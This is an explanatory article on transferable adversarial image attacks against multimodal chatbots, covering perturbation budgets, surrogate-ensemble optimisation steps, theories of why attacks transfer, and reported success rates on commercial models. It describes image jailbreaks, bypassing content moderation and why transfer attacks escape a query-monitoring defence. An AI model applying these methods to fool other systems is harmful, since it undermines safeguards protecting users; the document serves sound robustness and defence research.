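# Transferable adversarial attacks on multimodal models: objectives, convergence and limits

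## Attacking a model whose insides are hidden

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model misreads it. In a standard illustration, which *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) also uses, a network labels a photograph "panda", then gives a different answer after a small, carefully computed change to the pixels that a person cannot see. Researchers first found adversarial examples for image classifiers, networks that pick one label from a fixed list. Multimodal models, which take images and text and answer in text, have the same weakness. Papers also call these models VLMs, LVLMs or MLLMs, and the best known are chatbots that accept photographs.

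The companies behind the largest multimodal models do not publish the models' parameters, the billions of numbers set during training. An attacker can instead optimise the alteration until open models misread the picture, then give the picture to the hidden model and hope that it makes the same error. The open models are called surrogates, and the hidden one is called the victim. An attack transfers if it succeeds on a victim that was not used in the optimisation. Transfer is not guaranteed, and much of the research since 2023 has tried to make it happen more often.

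### The budget and the goal

The attacker changes an original image $x$ to $x+\delta$, where $\delta$ is called the perturbation. A budget, $\varepsilon$, limits the size of the perturbation, since otherwise the attacker could swap one picture for another. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023), a comparison of dozens of attack methods, describes two common measures of this size, the length of the vector of changes and the largest change to any single pixel value. Work on multimodal models mostly uses the largest change, so the condition is $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$.

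A digital colour image stores three numbers for each pixel (red, green and blue), each between 0 and 255. With a budget of 16/255, an attacker can raise or lower each number by at most 16, so a value of 128 may end up anywhere from 112 to 144. On a scale from 0 to 1, the same budget is about 0.063, or six per cent of the full range. The attacker may change every value in the image, and an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has 150,528 of them. This partly explains how such small changes can have such a large effect.

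Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*, used a budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale and then tried values from 2 to 64. Larger budgets increased the measured perceptual difference from the original image, but the effect on the model's answer levelled off. At a budget of 16, the change can show as faint grain in smooth areas of some images, such as sky, although most papers describe their perturbations as imperceptible.

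Attacks can also be untargeted, where any wrong answer counts as success, or targeted, where the attacker wants a particular wrong answer and specifies it with a target image or text. For a classifier with true label $y$ and chosen label $y^\star$, *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) defines untargeted success as $f(x+\delta)\neq y$ and targeted success as $f(x+\delta)=y^\star$. A multimodal model answers in free sentences, so a targeted attack on it needs an answer close enough in meaning to the target, and researchers do not agree on how close that has to be. In the experiments of *Chain of Attack* (2024), getting large multimodal models to give an unrelated answer was much easier than getting them to give the chosen one.

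### Three levels of access

An attacker with full access to the parameters (the white-box setting) can compute a gradient, which gives the size and direction of the change in the model's output if any one pixel value rose slightly. The attacker can then find an adversarial example with the same methods used to train a network.

An attacker who sees only the model's answers has to estimate the gradient by trial, usually by sending many slightly different copies of the image and watching how the replies change. Systems that return an answer without a confidence score give the attacker less information per query. Zhao and colleagues used a hundred queries for each gradient estimate. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, built a monitor to detect this kind of querying. The service stores each account's recent images, measures how close each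 new image is to the most similar stored ones, and flags the account when the images are too close together. They set the threshold so that one in a thousand ordinary images would raise an alarm, and found that the existing query attacks they tested were easy to catch.

The third attacker optimises the image offline, on surrogate models, and sends the victim only the finished image with an ordinary question. Chen and colleagues concede that their monitor cannot detect this kind of attack, because there is no sequence of queries to monitor. A defender has to judge the single image, a task they say has proved difficult.

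A transfer attack also avoids accounts, query fees and rate limits, and the attacker can try the same picture on any number of victims, including models released after the picture was made. On one surrogate, Zhao and colleagues produced an adversarial image in less than a second on average. Recent methods take more computation. *Beyond Random Starts* (Shahgir, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports that they usually need hundreds of optimisation steps per image, each running through several networks. The attacker also can't tell whether the perturbation works on a victim until someone tries it there.

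The term "black-box" covers both attacks that query the target model and attacks made without querying it. These are quite different achievements, so readers have to check which one a paper's black-box success rate measures.

### From pixels to an answer

A typical multimodal model has three parts. An image encoder cuts the picture into small squares and turns each into a list of numbers, or vector, called a patch token. Many encoders also produce one vector for the whole image, called its embedding. A connector then converts these vectors into a form that the language model accepts. In some models the connector is little more than a matrix multiplication, while in others it is a small network, such as the querying transformer in BLIP-2, an open model from 2023. The language model takes the converted vectors and the text of the question and writes an answer. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026),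 in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, stress how much current systems vary in their encoders, projection mechanisms, language models, training and size. An attacker who knows only the open designs therefore has to guess how a closed model is built.

In this design the language model receives the image only as vectors from the encoder, never as pixels. If the encoder turns a photograph of a dog into vectors that normally go with a street market, the language model will describe a market, fluently and with no sign of error. The error can also continue past the first reply, as it did when Zhao and colleagues gave altered images to MiniGPT-4, an open model, and asked follow-up questions.

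Attackers therefore concentrate on the image encoder, and the surrogate they reach for most often is CLIP. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced it, together with a dataset of 400 million images paired with text from the internet. CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder whose outputs have the same length, so that one can compare a picture with a sentence directly. The comparison uses cosine similarity,

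$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|},$$

which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed.

Each training batch contains $N$ images and their $N$ texts, which form $N\times N$ possible pairs. Of these, $N$ are true and $N^2-N$ are false, so a batch of 1,000 images and their texts has 999,000 false pairs. Training adjusts both encoders together to raise the cosine similarity of the true pairs and lower that of the false ones (*Machine Learning for Brain Disorders*, 2023). In the resulting shared space, a photograph of a market lies near the words "a busy street market" and near other photographs of markets, though it may share almost no pixels with them.

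The attacker can score how much an image looks like a market to an encoder. Because CLIP's parameters are public, the attacker can also compute the gradient of that score with respect to every pixel.

### The baseline objective

Take a source image $x_s$, the one to alter, and a target image $x_t$, which shows what the victim should report instead. Take $M$ surrogate encoders $E_1,\dots,E_M$. In the form that Shahgir and colleagues give, the attacker looks for

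$$\delta^*=\arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathrm{sim}\big(E_i(x_s+\delta),\,E_i(x_t)\big),$$

where sim is a measure of similarity, normally the cosine. In words: among all perturbations that change no pixel value by more than $\varepsilon$, find the one that brings the embedding of the altered image closest to the embedding of the target image, on average over the surrogates. Each surrogate embeds both images, because vectors from different encoders live in different spaces and a comparison between them would mean nothing. To a human eye the result still looks like the source. To the surrogates it looks like the target.

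The formula does not include the victim model, so the attacker maximises a stand-in for success. A high value shows only that the surrogates misread the image.

Early on, Zhao and colleagues compared two targets for adversarial images, the embedding of a sentence and the embedding of an image that a text-to-image generator had drawn from that sentence. Matching the sentence directly gave much higher similarity to it on the surrogate. With one version of CLIP, the similarity was 0.570, against 0.302 for images optimised towards the generated picture. On the victim models, however, the images optimised towards the picture produced answers closer to the target sentence. Zhao and colleagues suspected that matching the sentence directly had overfitted to quirks of the surrogate that other models do not share. Their result is a good reason for caution about any method whose main evidence is higher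 similarity on the surrogates.

An untargeted version of the objective needs no target image. *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks* (2023) maximises the average of $\|E_i(x_s+\delta)-E_i(x_s)\|_2^2$ over the surrogates, which pushes the embedding as far as possible from where it started. Untargeted attacks are easier largely because the embedding can move in any direction away from the original.

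### One iteration

No formula gives the best perturbation directly, so the attacker starts from an initial perturbation, usually random noise within the budget, and improves it in small steps. Let $S(\delta)$ be the average similarity in the objective above. Each iteration runs as follows.

1. Encode. Every surrogate computes the embedding of $x_s+\delta$. The embedding of the target image stays the same throughout, at least in this plain version.
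2. Compare. For each surrogate, take the cosine similarity of the two embeddings, then average to get $S(\delta)$.
3. Take the gradient. Run the computation backwards through the encoders to the pixels. The outcome is one number per pixel value, positive where a brighter value would raise the similarity and negative where a darker one would.
4. Step. Move every pixel value by the same small amount $\alpha$ in the direction that the sign of its gradient indicates.
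5. Clip. Pull back any value that has gone beyond the budget or outside the range a pixel can have.

Steps three to five fit in one line:

$$\delta\leftarrow\mathrm{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]}\big(\delta+\alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_\delta S(\delta))\big),$$

followed by a second clip that keeps $x_s+\delta$ between 0 and 1, or between 0 and 255. Suppose a pixel value starts at 200 under a budget of 16 and the gradient keeps pointing upwards. The value climbs step by step to 216 and stays there, however many iterations follow. A value that starts at 250 stops at 255, because no pixel can be brighter. If the gradient changes sign later on, as it often does once other pixels have moved, the value comes back down.

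Taking only the sign of the gradient discards its size. This suits a budget that limits every pixel value equally, because a value with a weak gradient can still change by the full amount allowed. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed the sign step in 2014 as a single step that uses the full budget. Projected gradient descent, which Zhao and colleagues used, takes many small steps and clips between them. Later step rules such as momentum change only the fourth stage.

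The procedure resembles training, except that the gradient changes the image instead of the model's parameters, which stay fixed.

### From handwritten digits to chatbots

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, gave adversarial examples their name. They searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a classifier output a chosen label, and found one that was hard to see for every network and image they studied. More surprisingly, these examples also caused errors in other networks. On a standard handwritten-digit dataset, examples made for one small network caused an error rate of 20.3% in a second network with smaller layers, while examples made for the second caused an error rate of 6.6% in the first. Random noise of greater average size caused no errors in either, so the damage came from the direction of the change rather than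 its size. Some harmful directions also worked on networks that had started from different settings, or had even learned from entirely separate images.

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, turned this into an attack on a remote system. They sent synthetic images to a classifier hosted by the company MetaMind, trained a substitute on the labels it returned, and made adversarial examples on the substitute. The hosted classifier misclassified 84.24% of them. The attack was untargeted. Building the substitute required querying the victim, and they tried to keep the number of queries low, partly because a large number would be easy to notice.

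Liu and colleagues made adversarial examples without querying the target model. They took five ready-made networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and tested how well examples made on one fooled the others. Untargeted examples transferred readily, with the other networks classifying between 5% and 39% of the images correctly. Targeted examples almost never made the other networks give the chosen label until Liu and colleagues optimised on several networks at once (an ensemble). Images made this way also fooled Clarifai, a commercial labelling service whose model and training data they did not know. However, the perturbations were large, with a typical change per pixel value of about 23 on the 0–255 scale, more than a budget of 16 would permit anywhere in the image. Transfer also remained erratic; *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) reports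 rates from a few per cent to almost 100%, depending on the models and the data.

Zhao and colleagues brought the question to multimodal models. They optimised images on CLIP and similar encoders and measured how close each victim model's answer came to the target text. Unaltered images already scored around 0.4 on this measure. The "surprisingly high" success described in their abstract refers to attacks that also queried the victim model.

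| Victim | Unaltered image | Transfer alone | Transfer plus queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniDiffuser | 0.402 | 0.700 | 0.743 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 0.417 | 0.522 | 0.614 |
| LLaVA | 0.388 | 0.400 | 0.542 |

Transfer alone worked well on UniDiffuser, an image-and-text generator with 1.4 billion parameters, but had little effect on LLaVA, a conversational model with 13 billion. Size cannot fully explain the difference, since MiniGPT-4 is slightly larger than LLaVA and was more vulnerable. Zhao and colleagues say that transfer depends on how closely the surrogate resembles the victim.

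Dong, Chen and colleagues (2023) then attacked commercial chatbots in *How Robust is Google's Bard to Adversarial Image Attacks?*, counting any wrong image description as a success. Transfer alone succeeded with 22% of their images on Bard, the predecessor of Gemini. The same images misled Bing Chat 26% of the time and Baidu's ERNIE Bot 86%. The workshop version of the paper adds a figure of 45% for GPT-4V.

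Three years later, Nie and colleagues report an average targeted success rate of 77.1% on ten commercial models, including GPT-5.4, Claude-4.6 and Gemini-3.1. Two earlier methods, M-Attack and FOA-Attack, reach 36.2% and 44.0% with the same three CLIP surrogates. These rates are not directly comparable with those from 2023, because the victim models and the definition of success both changed. Still, it is striking that targeted attacks, which are harder, now succeed more often than the easier kind did against Bard, and that attackers still use CLIP.

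### Who else needs such perturbations

Researchers mostly present these methods as tests. A developer who wants to know how a model behaves at its worst has to search for the inputs that cause that behavior, and testing with random noise will not find them. The failures can have practical consequences. For example, Nie and colleagues got unsafe images past content moderation.

Adversarial training adds adversarial examples, with their correct answers, to the training data. Szegedy and colleagues tried it on a small digit network and brought its test error below 1.2%, compared with about 1.3% for the best conventional technique they cite. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) notes that the approach was impractical at the time because each example required its own computationally intensive optimisation. Gradient steps that need less computation removed much of that obstacle.

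Adversarial perturbations can also help people keep models away from their images. Shahgir and colleagues list CAPTCHAs that automated solvers cannot read, protection against facial recognition, and pictures that resist unauthorised use as training data. The same perturbations could hinder automated scraping. Someone protecting a picture is in the same position as an attacker with no access to the target model, because nobody can know which models will process the picture. The protector's task is arguably harder, since an attacker may need to fool only one current model, while a published photograph has to withstand every model anyone runs on it, including future ones. Optimisation time also grows in proportion to the number of images, so speed matters to protectors of large collections at least as much as to attackers.

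## Why a perturbation made on one model works on another

The baseline objective contains no term for the victim, so a perturbation can transfer only through something the victim and the surrogates share. Some researchers look for this in the training data, others in the models' gradients or the geometry of their internal vectors. These explanations are mostly compatible.

### Patterns that models use and people don't see

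Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that a classifier learns any pattern that predicts the label, whether or not a person could see it. They define a feature as a function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled so that its average is zero. With two classes, labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

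$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\cdot f(x)\,]\ge\rho>0.$$

It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst perturbation the budget allows:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\; y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0.$$

A non-robust feature helps a classifier on ordinary images, but an attacker can change it without anyone noticing. For example, a faint texture might be more common in photographs of cats, and an attacker could add it to a photograph of a dog. Two models trained on similar photographs have probably both learned to rely on the texture, so adding it will shift both models' predictions towards "cat".

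To test this, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled to a person, with dogs labelled as cats, for example. They took images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, perturbed each one until a standard network assigned it to another class, then labelled it with that class. They trained new networks on these images alone and tested them on ordinary photographs with correct labels. When the wrong labels were chosen at random, the new networks scored 63.3%, compared with 95.3% after normal training. If the perturbations were meaningless noise, the networks should have scored about 10%, the rate for guessing.

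A small part of that 63.3% may come from traces of visible features that the perturbation also introduced. A second version of the experiment avoids this problem by assigning the wrong labels according to a fixed rule. For example, every dog was labelled a cat, so anything the network learned from the visible content would lower its score on ordinary photographs. The networks still reached 43.7%. On a reduced version of ImageNet, they reached 87.9% in the first version of the experiment and 64.4% in the second.

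Ilyas and colleagues tested the link to transfer by training five different architectures on fixed-rule images made with a ResNet-50, a common image classifier. The architectures that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples. Five architectures are not many, but Ilyas and colleagues also cite Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed perturbations that deliberately do not transfer. Networks could not learn a good classifier from these perturbations. The perturbations still fooled the network they were made for, so some adversarial examples must have another cause, as Ilyas and colleagues concede. Their account therefore explains transfer better than it explains adversarial examples in general.

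How much meaning these hidden patterns carry matters for targeted attacks. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes the account and describes the patterns as noise-like and meaningless to people. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many are entangled with robust features, so a small pattern that looks meaningless on its own is part of a larger one that a person would recognise. That paper used this connection to make targeted examples that transferred very well. Other non-robust features are accidents of one dataset, and there is little reason to expect a model trained on different data to share them.

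All of these experiments used classifiers. The account plausibly extends to CLIP and multimodal models, which learn from large and probably overlapping collections of internet images, but a relabelling experiment on CIFAR-10 cannot confirm this.

### Aligned gradients

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, leave aside where the common element comes from and ask how much of it a given attack needs. Let $\ell$ be the victim's loss, the quantity that the attacker wants to raise, and $\hat\ell$ the surrogate's. For a small perturbation the victim's loss is close to a straight line:

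$$\ell(x+\delta)\approx\ell(x)+\delta\cdot\nabla\ell(x).$$

Suppose the budget limits the length of the perturbation to $\varepsilon$ (an L2 budget). The attacker sees only the surrogate, so the best choice is a step of length $\varepsilon$ along the surrogate's gradient. Substituting that step gives the rise in the victim's loss:

$$\Delta\ell\approx\varepsilon\,\|\nabla\ell\|\,\cos(\nabla\hat\ell,\nabla\ell).$$

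The cosine between the surrogate's gradient and the victim's is the fraction of a white-box attack's damage that remains after transfer, because an attacker with full access to the victim could use the victim's own gradient and make the cosine 1. The other factor, the size of the victim's gradient, does not depend on the surrogate. It explains why some victims are easier to fool than others, whichever surrogate the attacker picks.

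Most work on multimodal models uses a pixel-wise budget. The attacker then takes the sign of the surrogate's gradient, and the fraction becomes $\mathrm{sign}(\nabla\hat\ell)\cdot\nabla\ell\,/\,\|\nabla\ell\|_1$. This measures how often the two gradients agree on whether a pixel value should go up or down, with more weight on the values that most affect the victim's loss.

Demontis and colleagues checked the formula on images of handwritten eights and nines. They trained victims on 5,900 images and surrogates on a different 5,900, and never queried the victims. The models ranged from linear classifiers to small neural networks, each in a complex version and a simpler one trained to be smoother. More of the white-box damage carried over when the surrogate's gradients aligned better with the victim's. The simpler surrogates also transferred better on average, even when trained on only a fifth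 of the training data. The same held for classifiers that detect Android malware.

Demontis and colleagues explain the second result by arguing that a complex surrogate has a bumpy loss surface, and that many of the bumps depend on which images were in its training set. The attack climbs the nearest bump, which may not exist on the victim's loss surface. To measure this, they retrained each surrogate on ten different samples of data and recorded how much the loss at a given point varied. Perturbations transferred worse from surrogates whose loss varied more. However, perturbations made on the simpler surrogates had to be larger and more visible to work.

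"Simpler" here means simpler than another version of the same kind of model, and the largest networks in the digit experiment had only two layers of 50 units, so the results don't show that a small CLIP is a better surrogate than a large one. An attacker also can't use the cosine to choose a surrogate for a closed model, because computing it requires the victim's gradient.

### Overfitting to the surrogate

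A transfer attack can overfit in the same way a model can. A model overfits when its parameters fit peculiarities of the training examples, which shows up as worse performance on new examples. In a transfer attack, the optimization adjusts pixels instead of parameters, the surrogate models serve as the training examples, and the victim model is the new example. An image has far more adjustable pixel values than an attacker has surrogates, so the perturbation can easily fit the surrogates' peculiarities.

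In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) made untargeted adversarial examples on a ResNet-50 with a budget of 16/255, once with a single step and once with ten smaller steps. The table gives the attack success rate on the surrogate and on three of the victims.

| Model | One step | Ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (surrogate) | 49.2% | 99.6% |
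| VGG-16 | 54.6% | 36.5% |
| Inception-v3 | 32.8% | 17.7% |
| ViT | 11.9% | 7.5% |

Adding nine steps to the attack doubled its success on the surrogate but reduced it on all seven undefended victim models tested, so comparing the two attacks on the surrogate alone would have favoured the one that transferred worse.

Part of the gap may come from the size of the perturbation. A single step moves every pixel value by the full budget, whereas ten small steps partly cancel wherever the gradient changes sign, so the one-step perturbation is larger overall. Taking ten steps also doesn't necessarily make an attack overfit. When Wang and colleagues added momentum, which carries the direction of earlier steps into later ones, ten steps reached 99.9% on the surrogate and 57.9% on VGG-16.

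### A linear example

A toy model makes it possible to calculate how much the shared and the private parts contribute. Suppose each model gives an image the score $w\cdot x$, and the attacker wants to raise it. The gradient is then simply $w$, for every image. Let model $i$ have

$$w_i=s+n_i,\qquad \|s\|=1,\quad \|n_i\|=2.$$

The vector $s$ is common to all models and represents their shared features, while $n_i$ is specific to model $i$. All these vectors are at right angles to one another, and each $n_i$ is deliberately longer than $s$.

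The attacker has $M$ surrogates and an L2 budget of 1, and attacks their average. The average gradient is

$$\bar w=s+\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}n_i.$$

The shared part stays at full length. The private parts point in different directions, so their average shrinks, and its squared length is $M\cdot 4/M^2=4/M$. The best perturbation is $\delta=\bar w/\|\bar w\|$, where $\|\bar w\|=\sqrt{1+4/M}$. An unseen victim $w_v=s+n_v$ has only $s$ in common with $\bar w$, so its score rises by

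$$w_v\cdot\delta=\frac{s\cdot s}{\|\bar w\|}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+4/M}}.$$

The same calculation for one of the surrogates gives $\sqrt{1+4/M}$.

| Surrogates $M$ | Rise on each surrogate | Rise on an unseen victim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.24 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| 16 | 1.12 | 0.89 |
| 64 | 1.03 | 0.97 |

With one surrogate, most of the perturbation budget goes into a direction that affects only that surrogate. A white-box attack on the victim would raise its score by 2.24. The transferred attack achieves a fifth of that, which is exactly the cosine between the two models' gradients, as given by the formula of Demontis and colleagues. As the number of surrogates $M$ grows, the effect on the surrogates falls and the effect on the victim rises, with their product always equal to 1. In this setting, a lower score on the surrogates therefore indicates a better attack, although an attacker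 watching the objective would assume the opposite.

The returns also diminish quickly. Going from one surrogate to four adds 0.26, the next twelve add 0.19, and the next 48 add less than 0.08. For large $M$ the distance from 1 is about $2/M$, so each doubling of the ensemble halves the remaining gain but takes twice the computation per step. Adding surrogates cannot raise the effect above 1, because at 1 the perturbation lies entirely along $s$ and the ensemble contains no information about $n_v$.

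The assumption that private parts are at right angles favors the attacker. Surrogates from one family, such as several versions of CLIP, may share features that the victim lacks. If half of each surrogate's squared private length is common to the whole family, the effect on the victim is $1/\sqrt{3+2/M}$, which starts at the same 0.45 but never exceeds 0.58, however many members of the family the attacker adds. Adding a different kind of surrogate should therefore help more than adding another of the same kind. Real networks are not linear, and the lengths 1 and 2 are invented, so the example explains the shape of the curve but does not predict success rates.

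### The same function through different representations

In the linear example, each model reads the pixels directly. Real models first turn the pixels into internal vectors, and two models may do this quite differently. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) ask in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* whether transfer depends on whether the attacker changes the pixels or the internal vectors. They took up the question because earlier attempts to transfer image jailbreaks, which are images meant to make a multimodal model comply with harmful requests, had failed.

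Take a network that turns an input $x$ into a representation $\phi(x)$, a vector of $H$ numbers, and computes its output as $f(x)=w\cdot\phi(x)$. Build a second network from it with an invertible matrix $Q$:

$$\tilde\phi(x)=Q^{-1}\phi(x),\qquad \tilde w=Q^{\top}w.$$

The two matrices cancel, so the outputs are identical for every input:

$$\tilde f(x)=(Q^{\top}w)\cdot(Q^{-1}\phi(x))=w\cdot QQ^{-1}\phi(x)=f(x).$$

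Both networks give the same output for every input, including the altered input $x+\delta$, so a perturbation of the input transfers perfectly, whatever $Q$ is.

Now add a perturbation $\delta$ to the representation instead. The first network's output changes by $w\cdot\delta$. The same vector added inside the second network changes its output by

$$(Q^{\top}w)\cdot\delta=w\cdot(Q\delta).$$

The two changes agree for every $\delta$ only if $Q^{\top}w=w$, which an arbitrary $Q$ will not satisfy. For example, suppose the first network stores two numbers as $(a,b)$ and outputs the first, while the second stores them as $(b,a)$ and outputs the second. Both output $a$. Adding 1 to the first stored number in each network raises the first network's output by 1 but does not change the second's. However, a change to the picture that raises $a$ raises both outputs by the same amount.

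How bad is the mismatch usually? Let $Q$ be a random rotation (reflections included), and let the attacker choose the best perturbation of the first network's representation under an L2 budget, which points along $w$. The transfer ratio, the effect on the second network divided by the effect on the first, is

$$R=\frac{w\cdot(Qw)}{\|w\|^2}.$$

A random rotation sends $w$ in a uniformly random direction, so $R$ is one coordinate of a random vector of length 1 in $H$ dimensions. Its distribution is symmetric about 0, so its mean is 0. The squares of the $H$ coordinates add up to 1 and all have the same distribution, so each averages $1/H$. Since the mean of $R$ is 0, its variance is also $1/H$.

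For $H=4096$, the width of three of the language models in the paper, the standard deviation of $R$ is 1/64. The effect on the second network is typically less than 2% of the intended effect, and half the time it has the wrong sign. The typical size of $R$ shrinks as $1/\sqrt H$. Gupta and colleagues describe the harm as falling exponentially with $H$, but their formulas give an exponential fall only for the chance of a large ratio. At this width, their bound puts the probability that $|R|$ exceeds 0.1 below three in a billion.

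The attacks on multimodal models in this literature use embeddings in their objective, but they perturb pixels, and each encoder computes its own embeddings of both the altered image and the target. The attacks therefore don't need the encoders to share an embedding space. Rotating an encoder's embedding space, for example, turns both vectors together and leaves their cosine similarity unchanged, so two surrogates that differ only by a rotation would give the attacker identical gradients.

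### Tests on classifiers, language models and multimodal models

Gupta and colleagues first trained ten ResNet18 classifiers on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random starting point. They optimised universal perturbations, each meant to push 20 images of one class into another, and applied them either to the pixels or at one of four internal layers. The pixel perturbations worked about as well on unseen networks as on the surrogates, or slightly less well. The internal ones worked on the surrogates but mostly failed on other networks, with occasional success at the first layer, where the networks have had the least opportunity to diverge. Neither a larger budget nor using up to seven surrogates improved transfer. In the linear example, adding surrogates would not help internal perturbations if the representations shared no direction at all, because there would be no $s$ for averaging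 to recover. However, the smallest budget was 0.25, which would be about four times 16/255 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, so the pixel results are weak evidence about subtle perturbations.

For language models, the internal attack was a soft prompt, a block of 80 freely adjustable vectors placed before the text. Gupta and colleagues optimised soft prompts that made a model answer harmful requests, then inserted them into other models with vectors of the same length. Transfers between eight models from different developers overwhelmingly failed. The team then fine-tuned one Llama model on three datasets and saved copies along the way, which gave 13 closely related models. Soft prompts transferred consistently between these models, often with no loss of success. The optimisation was unstable from run to run, which the team counts as a limitation of the language-model results.

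Their multimodal experiments used the Prismatic suite, a set of open models that combine various image encoders and language models. They optimised a text suffix on two models at a time and tested it on fourteen others. Success rates within a single attack ranged from 0 to 100%, and were higher when the surrogate and victim shared a language model. Sharing an image encoder made little or no difference, which is unsurprising because the models received no image in this test.

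They also compared the vectors that the connector passes to the language model, and found that no two multimodal models had similar vectors on 100 test images. When they skipped the encoder and connector and optimised these vectors directly against the language model, the attack did transfer. They conclude that the connector blocks the transfer of image jailbreaks, and that an image behaves more like a perturbation of the representation than like an input.

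That last step is an analogy and does not follow from the derivation. Every multimodal model receives the same pixels, so an altered photograph is an altered input in the proof's sense. But the proof also requires two networks that compute the same function, and real multimodal models do not. Gupta and colleagues note that targeted attacks on single images, such as those of Zhao and colleagues, do transfer, and that it remains unclear which difference between these attacks and universal jailbreaks determines whether an attack transfers. A cautious reading is that models interpret photographs similarly, but the strange images that would override their safety training vary much more from model to model.

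### Measuring how alike two models are

If transfer depends on likeness, it would help to measure likeness. Gupta and colleagues use cosine similarity between the two models' vectors for the same input, which requires vectors of equal length. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) has no such restriction. Give the same $n$ images to both models, and put the resulting vectors into the rows of two matrices, $X$ and $Y$. Subtract the average row from each. The linear version of CKA is then

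$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\|Y^{\top}X\|_F^2}{\|X^{\top}X\|_F\,\|Y^{\top}Y\|_F},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. An equivalent description is easier to picture. For each model, write out a table of how similar it makes every image to every other, which for 1,000 images has a million entries. CKA is the cosine similarity between the two tables when one reads each as a single long vector, as *SOTAlign* (2026) proves. It runs from 0 to 1, according to *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025), and a high value means that the two models agree on which images resemble each other.

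Nie and colleagues used CKA to look for a better layer to attack than the surrogate's output. On 1,000 captioned photographs, they compared the last five layers of two CLIP surrogates, B/16 and G/14, with those of the image encoders in two open victims, LLaVA-v1.6 and InternVL-3.5. The surrogates' last layers were not the most similar to the victims' layers. Between CLIP-G/14 and InternVL-3.5, for example, some pairs of earlier layers among the five had a higher CKA than the last pair. Within CLIP, several pairs of earlier image and text layers matched at least as well as the final pair, although training compares the two encoders only at the output. Nie and colleagues suggest that attacking only the last layer ties the perturbation to the surrogate's decision boundary.

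Nie and colleagues built their attack, O-Attack, on a range of late layers. In one comparison, including the late image layers raised the average success rate on six commercial models from 60.7% to 71.2%. This is better evidence than the CKA values because it comes from changing the layers and measuring transfer. Yet it doesn't show that similarity to the victim caused the gain. Averaging over many layers may reduce overfitting, as using more surrogates does, even if no single layer is more similar to the victim. The attack also uses the last 15 image layers of CLIP-G/14, far more than the five in the comparison with victims. Nie and colleagues chose these layers for their similarity to that encoder's own last layer. Nobody outside the companies can compute CKA for the commercial models.

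More generally, a high CKA does not imply that a perturbation will transfer, because CKA is calculated on ordinary photographs, and a perturbation changes an image in ways that ordinary photographs seldom vary. Two models could arrange 1,000 photographs identically and still have quite different gradients at each one, and the effect of a small perturbation depends on those gradients. Low values are ambiguous too. *Deconstructing deep active inference* (2023) warns that CKA can underestimate how similar layers of different types are, and in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) the values clustered by architecture.

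Rotation also leaves CKA unchanged. If $Y=XQ$ for a rotation $Q$, then $YY^{\top}=XQQ^{\top}X^{\top}=XX^{\top}$, so the two tables of similarities are the same and CKA is exactly 1. This is the case in which a perturbation of the representation has an expected transfer ratio of 0. Some pairs of independently developed language models studied by Gupta and colleagues come close to this case, with a CKA of 0.99 but an average cosine similarity below 0.05. The fine-tuned relatives had a CKA above 0.99 and an average cosine similarity above 0.9.

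## Which features the objective should match

An attacker cannot measure which features a closed model shares with the surrogates, but can choose which features the objective compares. The baseline compares one vector for the altered image with one for the target, both from the last layer of encoders trained on image-text pairs. Researchers have changed every part of this comparison, and most report higher success rates. However, their methods usually change several things at once, and some also use more surrogates, longer optimisation or a larger perturbation, so a better result does not show that the new features caused it.

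### A text, a generated image or a photograph

With $T(t)$ for the embedding that CLIP's text encoder gives a target sentence $t$, the simplest targeted loss, which the attacker minimises, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}=1-\cos\big(E(x_s+\delta),\,T(t)\big).$$

In *SGHA-Attack*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) repeated Zhao and colleagues' comparison of a sentence with a generated image as the target, using 1,000 source images and six open victim models. Targeted success was higher with the generated image on all six, rising from 27.6% to 61.0% on LLaVA, from 70.6% to 82.8% on BLIP-2, and from 4.1% to 15.6% on the 72-billion-parameter LLaVA-NeXT. Both attacks had the same budget and number of steps, and took 2.5 and 2.9 seconds per image, so extra computation is unlikely to explain the difference.

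One plausible reason is that no ordinary photograph has the same embedding as its caption. Matching the image's embedding directly to the sentence's may push it into a part of the surrogate's embedding space that real photographs never occupy, where other models need not agree with the surrogate.

A drawback of using a generated image is that it includes details that aren't in the text. For the sentence "a man flies his kite in a grassy park", the generator has to add the man's clothes, the weather and the camera angle. The attack then uses part of its budget to reproduce these details.

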